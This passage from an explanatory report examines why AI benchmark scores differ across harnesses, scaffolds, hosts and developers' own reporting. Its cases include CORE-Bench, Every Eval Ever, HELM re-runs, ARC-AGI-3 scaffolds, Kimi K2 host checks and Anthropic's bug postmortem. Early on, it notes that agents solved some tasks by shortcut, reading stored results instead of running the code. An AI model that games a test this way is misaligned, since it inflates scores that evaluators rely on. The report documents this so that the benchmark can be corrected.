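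The leaderboard page, *CORE-Bench Hard*, lists a manually corrected score only for Opus 4.5 with Claude Code. Comparing that 95.5% with the other models' automatic scores would be unfair, because the same errors may have lowered those scores too.

The team later examined the benchmark more thoroughly. Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, report 15 tasks with errors and 20 that agents could solve by a shortcut, such as reading a result already stored in the files instead of running the code. Errors of the first kind had mostly lowered scores, while shortcuts could raise them, so even the manually corrected 95% was not a clean measure of ability. The researchers fixed or removed the faulty tasks and added ten new ones. These are some scores on the corrected version, which has 39 tasks:

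| Model | CORE-Agent | Maker's scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 51.3% | 94.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 82.1% | 89.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 92.3% |

GPT-5.4 would seem far worse than Claude Opus 4.6 if they were tested only with CORE-Agent, but it scores higher by just one task when the models use their makers' scaffolds.

The corrected version also casts doubt on how much of Opus 4.5's original gain came from the scaffold. The model scored 36 points higher with Claude Code than with CORE-Agent on the old version, but less than eight points higher, or three tasks, on the new one. The cause is unclear from the scores because the model's settings differed between the two scaffolds and the set of tasks also changed. The old grader may have rejected many correct CORE-Agent answers, which the team had not re-marked by hand when it announced the 95% score.

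## A common format for results: Every Eval Ever

To standardize tasks, Harbor's developers had to rebuild each benchmark's environment and tests. Every Eval Ever standardizes only the record of a result and runs no tests. Contributors convert the scores and whatever the evaluators disclosed about how they were produced into one format, then add them to a public database.

The EvalEval Coalition, a network of researchers who study AI evaluation, launched the project in February 2026. Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) describe the format in *Every Eval Ever* and explore what researchers can learn from the collected records.

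### Five blocks of information

Each record covers one evaluation run of one model:

| Block | Content | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Who ran the test, and whether the score comes from a log or a publication | A university group, copied from its paper |
| Model | Which model, and which company or program ran it | Llama-2-7B, platform unknown |
| Configuration | Temperature, reply limit, stop sequences and similar settings | Temperature 0, reply limit unknown |
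| Results | Score, metric, uncertainty, and whether higher or lower is better | Accuracy 45.2%, higher is better |
| Individual answers (optional) | Prompts, replies, correct answers and marks | None |

A record includes whether higher or lower scores are better, because a score of 0.31 is good on a test of toxic language and poor on a programming test. It also has a field for the name and version of the harness.

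For agents, the format can include time and cost. GPT-5.4 scored 45.1% on the agent benchmark CocoaBench with each of two scaffolds, Codex and OpenClaw, but the full run cost $111 with Codex and $166 with OpenClaw. A table listing only accuracy would not show this difference in cost.

### Translating and checking the records

The project provides converters for three harnesses: HELM, EleutherAI's lm-eval-harness and the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect AI. Like the compiler adapters, these converters have to interpret what they translate. HELM spreads one run over several files, so its converter takes the prompts from one file, the marks from another and the averages from a third. Contributors have also written converters for public leaderboards.

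A converter can also introduce assumptions. The format omits fields for unknown settings, but if the lm-eval-harness converter finds no numeric score for an individual answer, it stores a score of 0 and labels the answer wrong. An average recalculated from that file would then count the missing score as a mistake by the model.

A validation program checks each submission before it enters the database. It looks for required fields, correct data types and permitted values, and warns about probable duplicates. It does not check whether the score is right, so a submission with a zero score caused by a faulty stop sequence would pass.

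Every Eval Ever requires few fields. Batzner and colleagues chose this because a strict standard would exclude most existing results. By their figures, about 2,400 of some 229,600 results would qualify if every record had to name the platform that served the model.

Every Eval Ever also keeps records that contradict each other, and its maintainers do not decide which of two valid runs is correct. LLaMA-65B's two MMLU scores, 63.7 and 48.8, can both be in the database, each with its own identifier and the name of its harness. Nobody may overwrite an accepted record. To correct one, a contributor adds a new record and links the two. A retracted record stays in place with a label.

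### How much the database holds

On 4 May 2026, the database held about 229,600 results in 31 source formats, covering 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks. About 71% of the results came through alphaXiv, a website for reading and discussing research papers. Most of the database therefore consists of published numbers rather than logs from evaluation runs.

The model count is too high because different spellings of the same model's name count as separate models. The list of the most-tested models includes both "Claude-3.5-Sonnet" and "Claude 3.5 Sonnet", as well as "Human", the label for human baselines. A search for only one spelling of Claude 3.5 Sonnet would miss about half of its results.

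### One loss, two perplexities

Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts a text, and lower is better. At each position, the model assigns a probability to the token that comes next, and the loss is the negative logarithm of that probability. Adding up the losses gives a total, L. Dividing L by the length of the text and taking the exponential gives the perplexity.

The result depends on how the program measures length. For Llama-2-7B on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, Batzner and colleagues report 5.47 when the program divides by tokens and 8.79 when it divides by words. The two figures also reveal how many tokens the model uses per word:

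```
ln(token perplexity)  =  L / tokens  =  ln 5.47  =  1.699
ln(word perplexity)   =  L / words   =  ln 8.79  =  2.174

Tokens per word  =  (L / words) ÷ (L / tokens)
                 =  2.174 ÷ 1.699
                 =  1.28
```

Both figures are correct, so this is an inconsistent assumption, not a bug. Researchers often use perplexity to check how much a model loses when they compress it. The compression methods GPTQ and SpinQuant came with scripts that calculate perplexity per token, while EleutherAI's harness calculates it per word or per byte. Within one paper, the same script usually measures the model before and after compression, so researchers have little reason to say which kind of perplexity they mean, but this omission causes trouble when a reader compares two papers.

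Suppose someone compresses Llama-2-7B and its token perplexity rises from 5.47 to 6.00, which means the model has become worse. If that 6.00 were compared with the original model's word perplexity of 8.79, it would look like an improvement of almost a third. The compressed model's word perplexity would actually be about 9.90.

The choice of measure also changes comparisons between models. OPT-6.7B, an older model from Meta, has a token perplexity of 10.86 and a word perplexity of 12.29. Its token perplexity is twice Llama's, but its word perplexity is 1.4 times Llama's. Llama looks better per token because it splits the text into more tokens, so its total loss is divided by a larger number.

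For OPT, the formula gives 1.05 tokens per word, which is surprisingly low for a model that splits rare words into pieces. Batzner and colleagues state that the total loss was identical in both programs, but they may have differed in other ways, such as how much earlier text the model could see.

EleutherAI's harness already labelled its figure as word perplexity, so the format did not reveal this ambiguity. The format preserves the label so that a program can avoid mixing word and token perplexity. This works only if the label is there. Contributors entered the GPTQ figures by hand and had to specify the division by tokens themselves. A score copied from a paper that just says "perplexity" would remain ambiguous.

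### Re-running HELM

Batzner and colleagues also tested whether they could reproduce published results. They ran three small open models, Pythia-6.9B, Vicuna-7B and Falcon-7B, on fourteen of HELM's benchmarks. They converted HELM's official records and their own into the common format and compared the scores answer by answer.

They matched the answers using a fingerprint calculated from the text of the prompt and the correct answer. This worked for 39 of the 42 combinations of model and benchmark. The three failures were all on Entity-Matching, where models judge whether two product listings describe the same product. The official run and the new one each had 1,000 questions with the same IDs, but the two runs had no questions in common.

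The cause was a change in pandas, a common library for handling tables. HELM builds a table of product pairs and draws a random sample with a fixed seed, so it always picks the same row positions. A newer version of pandas put the rows in a different order, so the same positions held different pairs. Batzner and colleagues confirmed this by running HELM with the old and new versions. If they had matched the answers by number, they would have compared marks on unrelated questions without noticing.

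Pythia had the largest gap among the matched results, on a test of logical reasoning in plain language. All its official completions were empty and scored zero, while the new ones contained text and scored low but above zero. The model had begun each official completion with a line break, which was also the stop sequence, so HELM left the completion empty. RedSage-Bench's code had a similar fault.

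The common format showed the empty replies but not the reason for them. To find it, Batzner and colleagues had to check HELM's own files and source code, which indicated that the official run had used the hosting company Together AI, while the new run used Hugging Face's software on a local machine. The requested settings were the same.

On WikiFact, a test of factual knowledge, the official and new marks agreed in about 92% of cases for all three models. That sounds like a fairly good reproduction, but it is weak evidence. HELM lets the models answer this test with a lot of randomness, so two runs can differ even if nothing is wrong. If a model has the same chance p of succeeding on every question, two independent runs agree when both succeed or both fail:

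```
Agreement  =  p² + (1 − p)²
p = 4.2%:     0.002 + 0.918  =  0.92
```

Two runs of a model that almost always fails would therefore agree 92% of the time by chance. If some questions are easier than others, the runs could agree just as often with a higher average success rate.

The runs were not quite equivalent either. HELM's settings specified five completions per question, but the official files contain only one, while the new files contain all five. So a setting can be recorded correctly and still not match what happened in the run.

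Some smaller differences remain unexplained, mostly for Pythia. They could come from the numerical precision, the tokenizer or the software that ran the model, but the records are not detailed enough to show which.

### What the records leave out

The platform that served the model is missing or unknown in more than 98% of the results. This figure depends heavily on the large number of scores from papers. If each of the 31 source formats counts equally, the platform is present in 27% of results on average, and the temperature and the limit on reply length are each present in 23%. Every result includes the model's name.

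A common format lets readers count how often information is missing and see that a setting is unknown instead of assuming the usual value. It cannot recover information that the evaluators never published, so a user who finds two different scores for the same model will usually lack the information needed to explain them.

The format also has faults. The EvalEval Coalition's *Review summary*, from July 2026, lists 79 open comments on it. One user pointed out that an average over many tests, such as HELM's "mean win rate", looks just like the score of a single benchmark, so the user's program had to guess which was which. Another issue, which the developers have since closed, was that the results of two separate science tests, ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge, had the same file name.

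### A score cannot be run again

An RSQASM file contains the compiled quantum program, so anyone can run a new evaluator on it with a different gate fidelity or an extra term for laser error. Most records in Every Eval Ever contain only the final score, so nobody can work out from LLaMA-65B's 48.8, for example, what the model would have scored under a different rule.

The closest counterpart to an RSQASM file is the optional file of individual answers, which allows re-scoring. However, Pythia's official replies on the reasoning test are already empty in the converted records, so even a better scorer could not re-score them.

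Batzner and colleagues do not report how many records come with such a file. They name three datasets that include these files: 198 science questions with answers from 69 models, 350 questions for AI judges with answers from 55 models, and 63 word puzzles with answers from 46 models. If every model answered every question, the three datasets contain 35,810 marked answers. The share of records with individual answers is probably small, because most of the database comes from papers.

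They used item response theory, a standard method from educational testing, to estimate how hard each question in the three datasets is. The method assumes that a model of ability θ answers a question of difficulty b correctly with probability 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b)), then finds the values of θ and b that best fit the marks. The word puzzles were harder than the other questions and varied more in difficulty. This calculation requires a record of which questions each model got right, which average scores do not provide.

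A related project, OpenEval, mainly collects individual answers. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) reports more than 10.7 million of them, from 444 models on over 160,000 questions. OpenEval stores the original question separately from the prompt the model received, which would help with faults like the missing answer options in the BBQ prompts. Batzner and colleagues write that they are working with OpenEval to combine the data.

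### Evaluation Cards

The EvalEval Coalition also runs Evaluation Cards, a website that combines these records with descriptions of the benchmarks and models. For each score, it shows whether the settings needed to repeat the test are known, how well the benchmark is documented, who ran the test, and whether the score can be compared with others.

Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues (2026) report in *Evaluation Cards* that 96.5% of 50,461 results lack at least one of the settings they consider the minimum for repeating a test. For most tests, the minimum is just the temperature and the reply limit. In a later count on the website, in the EvalEval Coalition's *A reporting layer over evaluation infrastructure*, 78% of 134,652 results had at least one undisclosed setting. The website seems to use a different list of settings from the paper, so the drop does not show that evaluators have become more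 open.

In IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation*, Leshem Choshen, one of the leaders of Every Eval Ever, expects that with everything in one place, "the discrepancies will come to light". So far there is often nothing to compare, because Ghosh and colleagues found that 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had scores from only one party. Where several organizations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than the project's 5% threshold in 94 of 181 groups. The threshold does not account for chance, so some of these differences may mean little.

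The website can also hide differences between scores that are kept in the database. According to the EvalEval Coalition's *Quickstart*, the default view shows the median when a model has several scores on one benchmark. LLaMA-65B's two MMLU scores would appear as 56.25, which neither harness produced. Readers have to switch to the researcher view to see the separate scores.

### Do large developers take part?

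There is little sign that model developers submit their own results to Every Eval Ever. EvalEval Coalition's *Get a verified checkmark* invites all of them to do so through their organization's account, in return for a mark of verification, but names no company that has. Batzner and colleagues' list of source organizations does not include OpenAI or Anthropic. It includes Google DeepMind, with 108 results, but the company may not have submitted them, because the list also includes organizations whose public leaderboards contributors copied.

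About 8% of the results in the website's later count come from tests that developers ran on their own models. This figure, too, is based on who ran the test, not who submitted the record. It is uncertain because the July review still lists evaluator labels as inconsistent, particularly when a website republishes scores from elsewhere.

Developers' own results are also the least well documented. Ghosh and colleagues had reports from both the developer and an outside evaluator for 180 model-benchmark pairs. On average, the outside evaluators' records contained 16.6% of the basic settings, while the developers' contained none.

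## Developers' own scores, and one model served by many companies

Outsiders usually can't run a company's internal evaluation pipeline, so they can only test the model themselves and compare scores. In 2023 Google reported that Gemini Pro scored 71.8% on MMLU with five solved examples in the prompt. Outside researchers also used five examples and got 65.22%. Mai and Liang, in *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM*, explained why such scores were hard to reproduce. Many papers did not give the full prompt, and most developers did not report using an open-source harness. Google and OpenAI had also tested versions of PaLM 2 and GPT-4 that nobody else could run.

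Some comparisons also used different methods for different models. Google compared Gemini Ultra's 90.04% with the 86.4% OpenAI had reported for GPT-4. GPT-4 was given the ordinary five-example prompt, while Gemini Ultra wrote out its reasoning under a more elaborate procedure. With the ordinary prompt, Gemini Ultra scored 83.7%, below GPT-4's score.

Mai and Liang then tested 25 models with HELM. Gemini Pro got 70.0%, much closer to Google's figure than to the outside researchers', so the lower score is not always more accurate. But all eight models available only through a company's interface scored below their developers' figures, by an average of 3.1 points, while the 17 downloadable models averaged 0.5 points above theirs.

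Developers who pick favourable prompts for their own models could produce this pattern. HELM's scoring could too, because it is designed for single-letter answers. Claude 3 answered in full sentences until Mai and Liang added an instruction, and Anthropic's interface rejected their standard prompt for Claude 2. The scores alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI disclose

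Developers now publish more of their settings. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes the tests of Claude Fable 5.1, which the company released in September. OpenAI's model announcement from the same month, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives its settings in a short note and footnotes.

| Setting | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per task | Usually five, but 15 on Terminal-Bench 4.0 | No general figure |
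| Reasoning effort | Usually the maximum | Whichever level scored best |
| Token budget | At most 1 million tokens of context | No general figure |
| Scaffold | Stated for most agent benchmarks | Stated for a few |
| Omitted tasks | 34 of 200 on ProgramBench | Tasks on OSWorld 2.0 that need the internet |
| Time limits | None on ProgramBench (normally six hours) | None on ExploitGym (normally six hours) |

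Reasoning effort is a setting that controls how much a model thinks before it answers. If a developer tests several effort levels and reports only the highest score, that score is likely to be inflated by luck. Suppose a model is equally good at six levels, and each measured score has a standard error of 2 points. The highest of the six scores would overstate the model's true score by about 2.5 points on average. Real models usually improve with effort, which makes the bias smaller. On the programming test FrontierCode, Anthropic departs from its standard setting and reports Fable 5.1's score at medium effort because higher effort lowered the score.

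Anthropic's omission of 34 ProgramBench tasks is easier to justify. In ProgramBench, an agent rebuilds a program from a compiled copy, and hidden tests compare the two. In the omitted tasks, the original program itself passed less than 90% of the tests. Removing them corrects a fault, but Fable 5.1's 87.6% can no longer be compared with a score on all 200 tasks.

### One benchmark in two companies' tables

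Both companies report OSWorld 2.0, in which an agent operates a computer through screenshots, mouse and keyboard. Each task has several checkpoints, and the partial score gives credit for each one the agent reaches. Both tables include Claude Opus 5, which makes it possible to compare the two set-ups:

| | Anthropic's table | OpenAI's table |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.4% | 70.2% |
| Company's new model | Fable 5.1, 77.9% | GPT-6 Astra, 72.6% |
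| Tasks | August 2026 release | Offline part of the August 2026 release |
| Corrections | The benchmark authors' later fixes and Anthropic's own | Without Anthropic's changes |
| Who tested Opus 5 | Anthropic | The benchmark's authors |
| Effort | Maximum | Best level for Astra |
| Runs | Five | Not stated |
| Limit on actions | 500 per task | Not stated |
| AI grader, where needed | Claude Opus 4.8 | Not stated |

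Fable 5.1 leads Astra by 5.3 points in the companies' headline numbers, but Opus 5 also scored 5.2 points higher in Anthropic's set-up than in the one used for Astra. Fable 5.1 beat Opus 5 by 2.5 points and Astra beat it by 2.4, so the two new models are about level if the change of set-up affects every model equally. It may not, partly because Fable 5.1 got zero whenever its safeguards interrupted a task.

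Some of the 5.2-point gap probably comes from bugs in the benchmark. Anthropic reported faults in the task set-up and grading scripts to the benchmark's authors and tested its models with the fixes. Leaving out tasks that need the internet and setting the level of effort are design choices. Neither company gives Opus 5's score on the offline tasks with Anthropic's corrections, so readers cannot tell how much each difference contributes.

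The two companies also ran FrontierCode differently. Its grader fails any solution that changes files outside the task, even if the change is useful. Anthropic found that an instruction to be brief reduced such changes, but the scores it published came from runs without that instruction. OpenAI told Astra in a message to avoid "unrelated cleanup" and unnecessary test files. It said that the message resembled part of the one in Codex, and that it had not optimized the wording for the test.

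Astra scored 64.5% on the larger version of FrontierCode and Fable 5.1 scored 63.6%, but only one of the models received a hint about what the grader penalizes. Both companies' choices about the hint are defensible, but because they differ, Astra's 0.9-point lead means little.

OpenAI also ran Anthropic's models itself on HealthBench Professional, a medical test:

| Model | Anthropic's score | OpenAI's score |
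|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 63.3% | 60.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 62.1% | 58.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 59.8% | 56.4% |

The order is the same in both columns, but Fable 5 is practically tied with Astra's 63.4% on Anthropic's figure and 2.5 points behind it on OpenAI's. OpenAI used GPT-5.4 as the grader, adjusted the scores for length, and had Opus 5 answer when Fable 5.1 refused. The published scores do not separate the effects of these choices.

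### Where an outside run agrees, and where it doesn't

Outside tests can closely match developers' own scores. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which has 66 tasks, Anthropic reported 52.3% for Opus 5 and 42.0% for Fable 5, while the public leaderboard lists 51.8% and 44.5%. All four scores come from runs with Claude Code. Anthropic reports a standard error of 1.6 to 2 points for its own scores, so chance could explain both gaps.

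Even here, the ranking depends on the model version. Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%, just behind Astra's 57.9%. Claude Mythos 5.1, which is the same model with looser safeguards and restricted access, scored 60.9%. OpenAI's table lists only the Fable score for this benchmark, although it lists scores from Mythos models for two others. Fable's score is more relevant to customers without special access, and Mythos's to people studying what the underlying model can do.

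A much larger gap appeared on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar turn-based games whose rules a model has to work out for itself. OpenAI's announcement reports a score of 99.9% for Astra. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, confirms that score but also reports a second one of 62.7%.

The difference comes from the scaffold. ARC Prize's standard scaffold is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes the model writes. The second scaffold uses OpenAI's own features, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations.

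| Reasoning effort | Standard scaffold | With OpenAI's features |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Neither column contains an obvious bug. One shows how models perform with the standard, minimal scaffold, and the other shows what a customer can get from Astra. ARC Prize now reports both. But OpenAI's table lists Astra at 99.9% and Opus 5 at 30.2%, without stating which scaffold Opus 5 used. If it was the standard one, Astra's lead with the same scaffold is 32.5 points instead of 69.7.

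### Why developers want their own settings

OpenAI argues that its ARC-AGI-3 settings better match real use. It makes a similar point about a cybersecurity test that stops an agent after 300 turns. GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, scored 5.5% with that limit and 11.5% in a run that hit fewer limits. OpenAI notes that its customers would not face the limit, so the lower score understates what they could do with the model.

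Developers also find faults in benchmarks, and fixing them helps everyone. BenchCAD asks a model to write code for a three-dimensional part from pictures of it. Anthropic found that the official prompt mixed up all four camera positions. It also found that the grader rejected some correct shapes because of how the code returned them, a problem it had noticed with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The benchmark's public code now includes both corrections. A rule against changing the benchmark would have left the prompt wrong and penalized a competitor's model.

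These are good reasons to publish a score under the developer's settings, but not to publish only that score. A developer has more reason to investigate a fault that lowers its model's score than one that raises it. If it also publishes a score on the official version, outsiders can check at least one of the two numbers.

### Kimi K2 on different companies' servers

Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, lets other companies download and host its model Kimi K2. Customers of different hosts should get the same model, but each host has its own hardware, software and settings. Moonshot checks the hosts with a program called K2 Vendor Verifier.

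The verifier mainly checks tool calls, the structured requests a model generates to have a program do something, such as search a database. According to EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, the verifier sends each host the same conversations, with a list of available tools. It then compares how each reply ended, and any tool calls it contained, with replies from Moonshot's own service.

Comparing hosts of Kimi K2 is closer to McKeeman's compiler tests than most AI evaluations are, because the hosts are supposed to run the same model. Two different models may give different answers without either being faulty. Moonshot's service also provides a reference, which the quantum compilers lacked.

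The program checks two things. One is whether the model calls a tool in the same situations as on Moonshot's service. The other is whether the call has the required form. If a weather tool needs a city and a date, for example, a call without the date fails. These are some of the results for the reasoning version, K2 Thinking, from November 2025 in Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier*:

| Service | Replies ending in a tool call | Calls in the right form |
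|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | 1,958 | 100% |
| Moonshot Turbo | 1,984 | 100% |
| Fireworks | 1,703 | 100% |

All three look perfect if only the form counts. But on Fireworks the model called a tool 255 times fewer than on Moonshot's main service, a drop of 13%. The tests ran at a temperature of 1.0, so some variation is normal. A rough calculation shows how much to expect. If the replies are independent, the variance of each count cannot be larger than its expected value:

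```
Difference                         1,958 − 1,703       =  255
Largest likely standard deviation  √(1,958 + 1,703)    ≈  61
```

The difference is more than four standard deviations, so chance is unlikely to explain it. The gap of 26 between Moonshot's own two services is well within the normal range. The cause is not clear from the counts, but it could be a bug at Fireworks or a setting that differs from Moonshot's.

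Two hosts can make the same number of tool calls but in different conversations. For example, one might call tools only in the first half of the conversations and the other only in the second half. The verifier therefore also measures whether the calls occur in the same conversations.

### What changed after the comparisons

Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* reports that many complaints about strange benchmark scores for K2 Thinking came from users' wrong decoding settings. In response, the company fixed the temperature at 1.0 and top-p at 0.95 for thinking mode on its own service. It also began checking that users' programs send the model's earlier reasoning back correctly. Moonshot AI's *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* points people who run other benchmarks to a recommended configuration.

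Moonshot still found a large difference between its own service and an outside host's on one benchmark, and further tests showed that such gaps were widespread. It then extended its checks beyond tool calls under a new name, Kimi Vendor Verifier.

The fault can also be on the reference side. The vLLM post *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an attempt to match Moonshot's results using vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running models. The post recommends versions of Kimi K2 with an updated chat template, which also formats the list of tools. The template comes with the model's files, so a host could follow Moonshot's instructions and still get worse results. The problem the verifier exposed was real, but the host wasn't responsible for all of it.

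### Three bugs at Anthropic

A developer's own service can also get worse without any change to the model. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* explains how three bugs lowered the quality of Claude's replies in August and early September 2025. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, one bug sent some requests to the wrong servers, another put odd characters or broken code into replies, and the third made the system choose worse output too often.

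The programmer Simon Willison (2025) collected the dates of the bugs from Anthropic's status page. One bug affected a small share of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 from 5 August to 4 September and got worse from 29 August. Another affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Haiku 3.5 from 26 August to 5 September. An evaluator who tested Sonnet 4 while these bugs were active could have got a lower score than one who tested it in July, even with the same model name and harness.

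Anthropic relied on benchmarks, safety tests, spot checks and small trial releases. These missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. If a stray character appears mid-solution but the final answer is right, a benchmark that marks only the answer gives full credit.

Rare bugs are also hard to detect from an average score. If a bug affects 1% of requests and turns half of those from right to wrong, the score falls by 0.5 points. On a test with 500 questions and a score near 80%, the standard error is about 1.8 points, so the drop would be too small to distinguish from sampling error. Detecting it at two standard errors would take about 25,600 questions, even if the normal score were known exactly.

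InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) explains that Anthropic ran Claude on three kinds of hardware and that the bugs affected each one differently, which made users' complaints seem inconsistent. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. When complaints jumped on 29 August, the company had no clear way to connect them with recent changes to its systems.

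A check like Moonshot's might have helped here. Sending the same prompts to every platform and comparing the full replies would reveal odd characters even where the final score stayed the same. The check would have helped less with the routing bug unless its requests went through the same routing system as users' requests.

### Does the developer interface count?

Researchers usually test models through a developer interface, or API, because a program can send thousands of questions that way. Most people use a website or an app, where the company may add instructions, tools and safeguards. OpenAI says its published scores may therefore differ slightly from what ChatGPT produces.

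The access route can even change which model answers. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* explains that when Claude Fable 5's safeguards blocked a prompt, Anthropic's apps passed it to Claude Opus 4.8. The API returned a refusal unless the evaluator had switched on a fallback to Opus 4.8. Some evaluators counted refusals as failures and others used the fallback, so the two groups measured different things under one model name.

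Labels help readers tell such scores apart. *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a successor that Anthropic released in November. The independent testing company Artificial Analysis gave the successor 65 points on its combined index and labelled the entry "Max, Default Fallback" in *Claude Fable 5.2 (Max, Default Fallback) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis*. The label means that the result may include answers from a second model.

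In November 2026, the same issue led to a dispute over election information. The consultancy Dewey Square Group had asked seven chatbots real voters' questions on behalf of the non-profit Innovating for the Public Good. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) reports that 13.9% of October's answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter, for example about a deadline. Claude gave wrong or outdated answers one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten.

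Anthropic objected that part of the test had used its developer interface, so some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. The non-profit replied that it got comparable results on the web interface, according to NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026).

Meta had made a similar objection to an earlier election test, in which researchers judged 51% of chatbots' answers inaccurate. VOA reported that Meta criticized the researchers for querying its model LLaMA 2 through an API rather than through the public Meta AI product.

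Anthropic's objection is plausible in general. In its tests of the Fable 5.1 generation, safety instructions on the Claude website improved the handling of harmful requests. But that does not show that the website gives more accurate voting deadlines. An instruction could make Claude refer voters to an official source, but it could not by itself supply a date the model lacks.

The non-profit's reply addresses the objection directly, but how convincing it is depends on how many questions the testers repeated. With 50 questions and an error rate of one in three, the margin of error would be about 13 percentage points either way, so the testers could miss a moderate improvement on the website. Asking the same questions through the API and the website on the same day, and publishing the answers, would give a clearer result. Even if the website did better, the API result would still matter to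 anyone using a voting guide that another company had built on Claude.

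## Where the comparison between compilers and AI models fails

The cases differ in how much of the pipeline researchers shared, and in what the shared part hid or added:

| Case | What was made common | What came to light | Bug or assumption | What the common layer hid or added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum compilers (Khusainov and colleagues) | Input circuits, output format, evaluator | Barriers compiled as gates; a 415.8-fold lead fell below tenfold | Both, not measured separately | Hid the laser error that Enola's design reduces |
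| Open LLM Leaderboard | Prompts, running, scoring | LLaMA-65B scored 48.8% or 63.6% on the same test | Both | Added its own faults on DROP, GSM8K and MATH |
| Reasoning models | Evaluation program, extraction, hardware | A baseline of 49.4% rose to 64.3% | Mostly assumption (the prompt) | Kept questions that models may have memorized |
| Cybersecurity tests | Nine pipeline settings | A line break cut a score to 0.0% | Both | Kept wrong answer keys; relied on one AI judge |
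| Harbor (Shi and colleagues) | Task format | Correct solutions failed their own tests | Mostly bugs | Added events that never fired and transcripts in place of sound |
| Every Eval Ever (Batzner and colleagues) | Record of results | HELM re-runs drew different questions or got empty replies | Both | One converter turned missing marks into zeros |
| Developers' own scores | Only the benchmark | Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 | Design choice | The standard scaffold dropped hidden reasoning |
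| Hosts of Kimi K2 | Test conversations, reference service | One host made 13% fewer tool calls | Unknown | The reference model's own template had needed an update |

In this analogy, a test question corresponds to a quantum circuit, the model to the compiler, and the answer to the compiled circuit. Shared code exposed faults on both sides, but models differ from compilers in ways that limit which faults the method can find and how much the new scores mean.

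### A common prompt changes the answers

The adapters translated the compilers' output after compilation had finished. But a language model needs a prompt before it can answer, and the prompt's wording affects the answer. *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (2026) calls prompt design "part of the evaluation, not a neutral wrapper around it".

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, took the code behind the Open LLM Leaderboard and changed only the character that separates the solved examples in the prompt, trying 30 characters such as commas and hash signs. On MMLU, the gap between the best and worst character was 18.3 points for Llama-3.1-8B, 23.5 for Qwen2.5-7B and 29.4 for Gemma-2-9B. By choosing the character, they could put any of the three models in first place. On a test of common sense, the gap was larger for the 70B Llama model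 (40 points) than for the 8B version (29.1 points).

The gap between the best and worst characters overstates the usual effect. GPT-4o scored 78.6% with "@" and 33.0% with "?", but averaged 69.3% over all the characters, with a standard deviation of 8.8 points. These figures imply that the question mark alone accounts for more than half of the variance. Without it, the standard deviation would be about 5.7 points, which is still larger than the gap between many adjacent models on a leaderboard.

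Part of this sensitivity may come from the scoring. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, gave seven models twelve differently worded prompts on six tests. On the science test ARC-Challenge, Gemma-2's score ranged from 25% to 90% when code compared the probabilities of the answer options. When an AI judge read written answers instead, the standard deviation across prompts fell from 28 points to 0.5. (The paper gives the range under the judge as 17 points, but twelve scores with that standard deviation can differ by at most about 2.4, so they probably meant 1.7.) The average correlation between the rankings of four open models under different prompts rose from 0.30 to 0.92.

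The judge marked written text while the older method used probabilities, so this was not pure re-scoring. The improvement was also smaller on the graduate-level test GPQA Diamond, where the correlation for the same four models rose only from 0.15 to 0.50. People then marked the answers to 50 questions from each test under all twelve prompts. On 73% of the questions, the twelve answers were all right or all wrong. On the other 27%, the prompt changed whether the model answered correctly, even though the models ran without random sampling. Average scores hide such changes when gains and losses cancel out.

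The judge also needs a correct answer to compare with. Questions about political views or values have no correct answer, and *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* cites several studies in which the order or labels of the options changed models' answers.

The best defence of the analogy is that a stored model reply, like a compiled circuit, is a finished output. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* gives an example from CTIBench, where the prompt asks for a severity code on the last line of the reply, but the released scorer takes the last code anywhere in it. Researchers applied both rules to the same stored replies. The rules disagreed in 30.4% of the cases where at least one of them found a code, and in 96.5% of such cases for Primus-Merged. Testing a new prompt would have required new replies, so the analogy works well for extraction and scoring but not for prompts.

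Khusainov and colleagues also had to standardize the compilers' inputs, by converting every circuit at the same optimization level. But researchers can prove that two circuits are equivalent. Wang and colleagues generated 14,799 variants of their test programs in QDiff using seven rules that preserve a circuit's meaning. Hua and colleagues had GPT-4o reword their prompts, and no rule guarantees that a reworded prompt sets exactly the same task.

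*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of repetition. Running the same prompt again tests whether a result is repeatable, while changing the wording or answer order tests whether it is robust. A harness with one fixed prompt can test only repeatability.

### How a program checks that two circuits are equivalent

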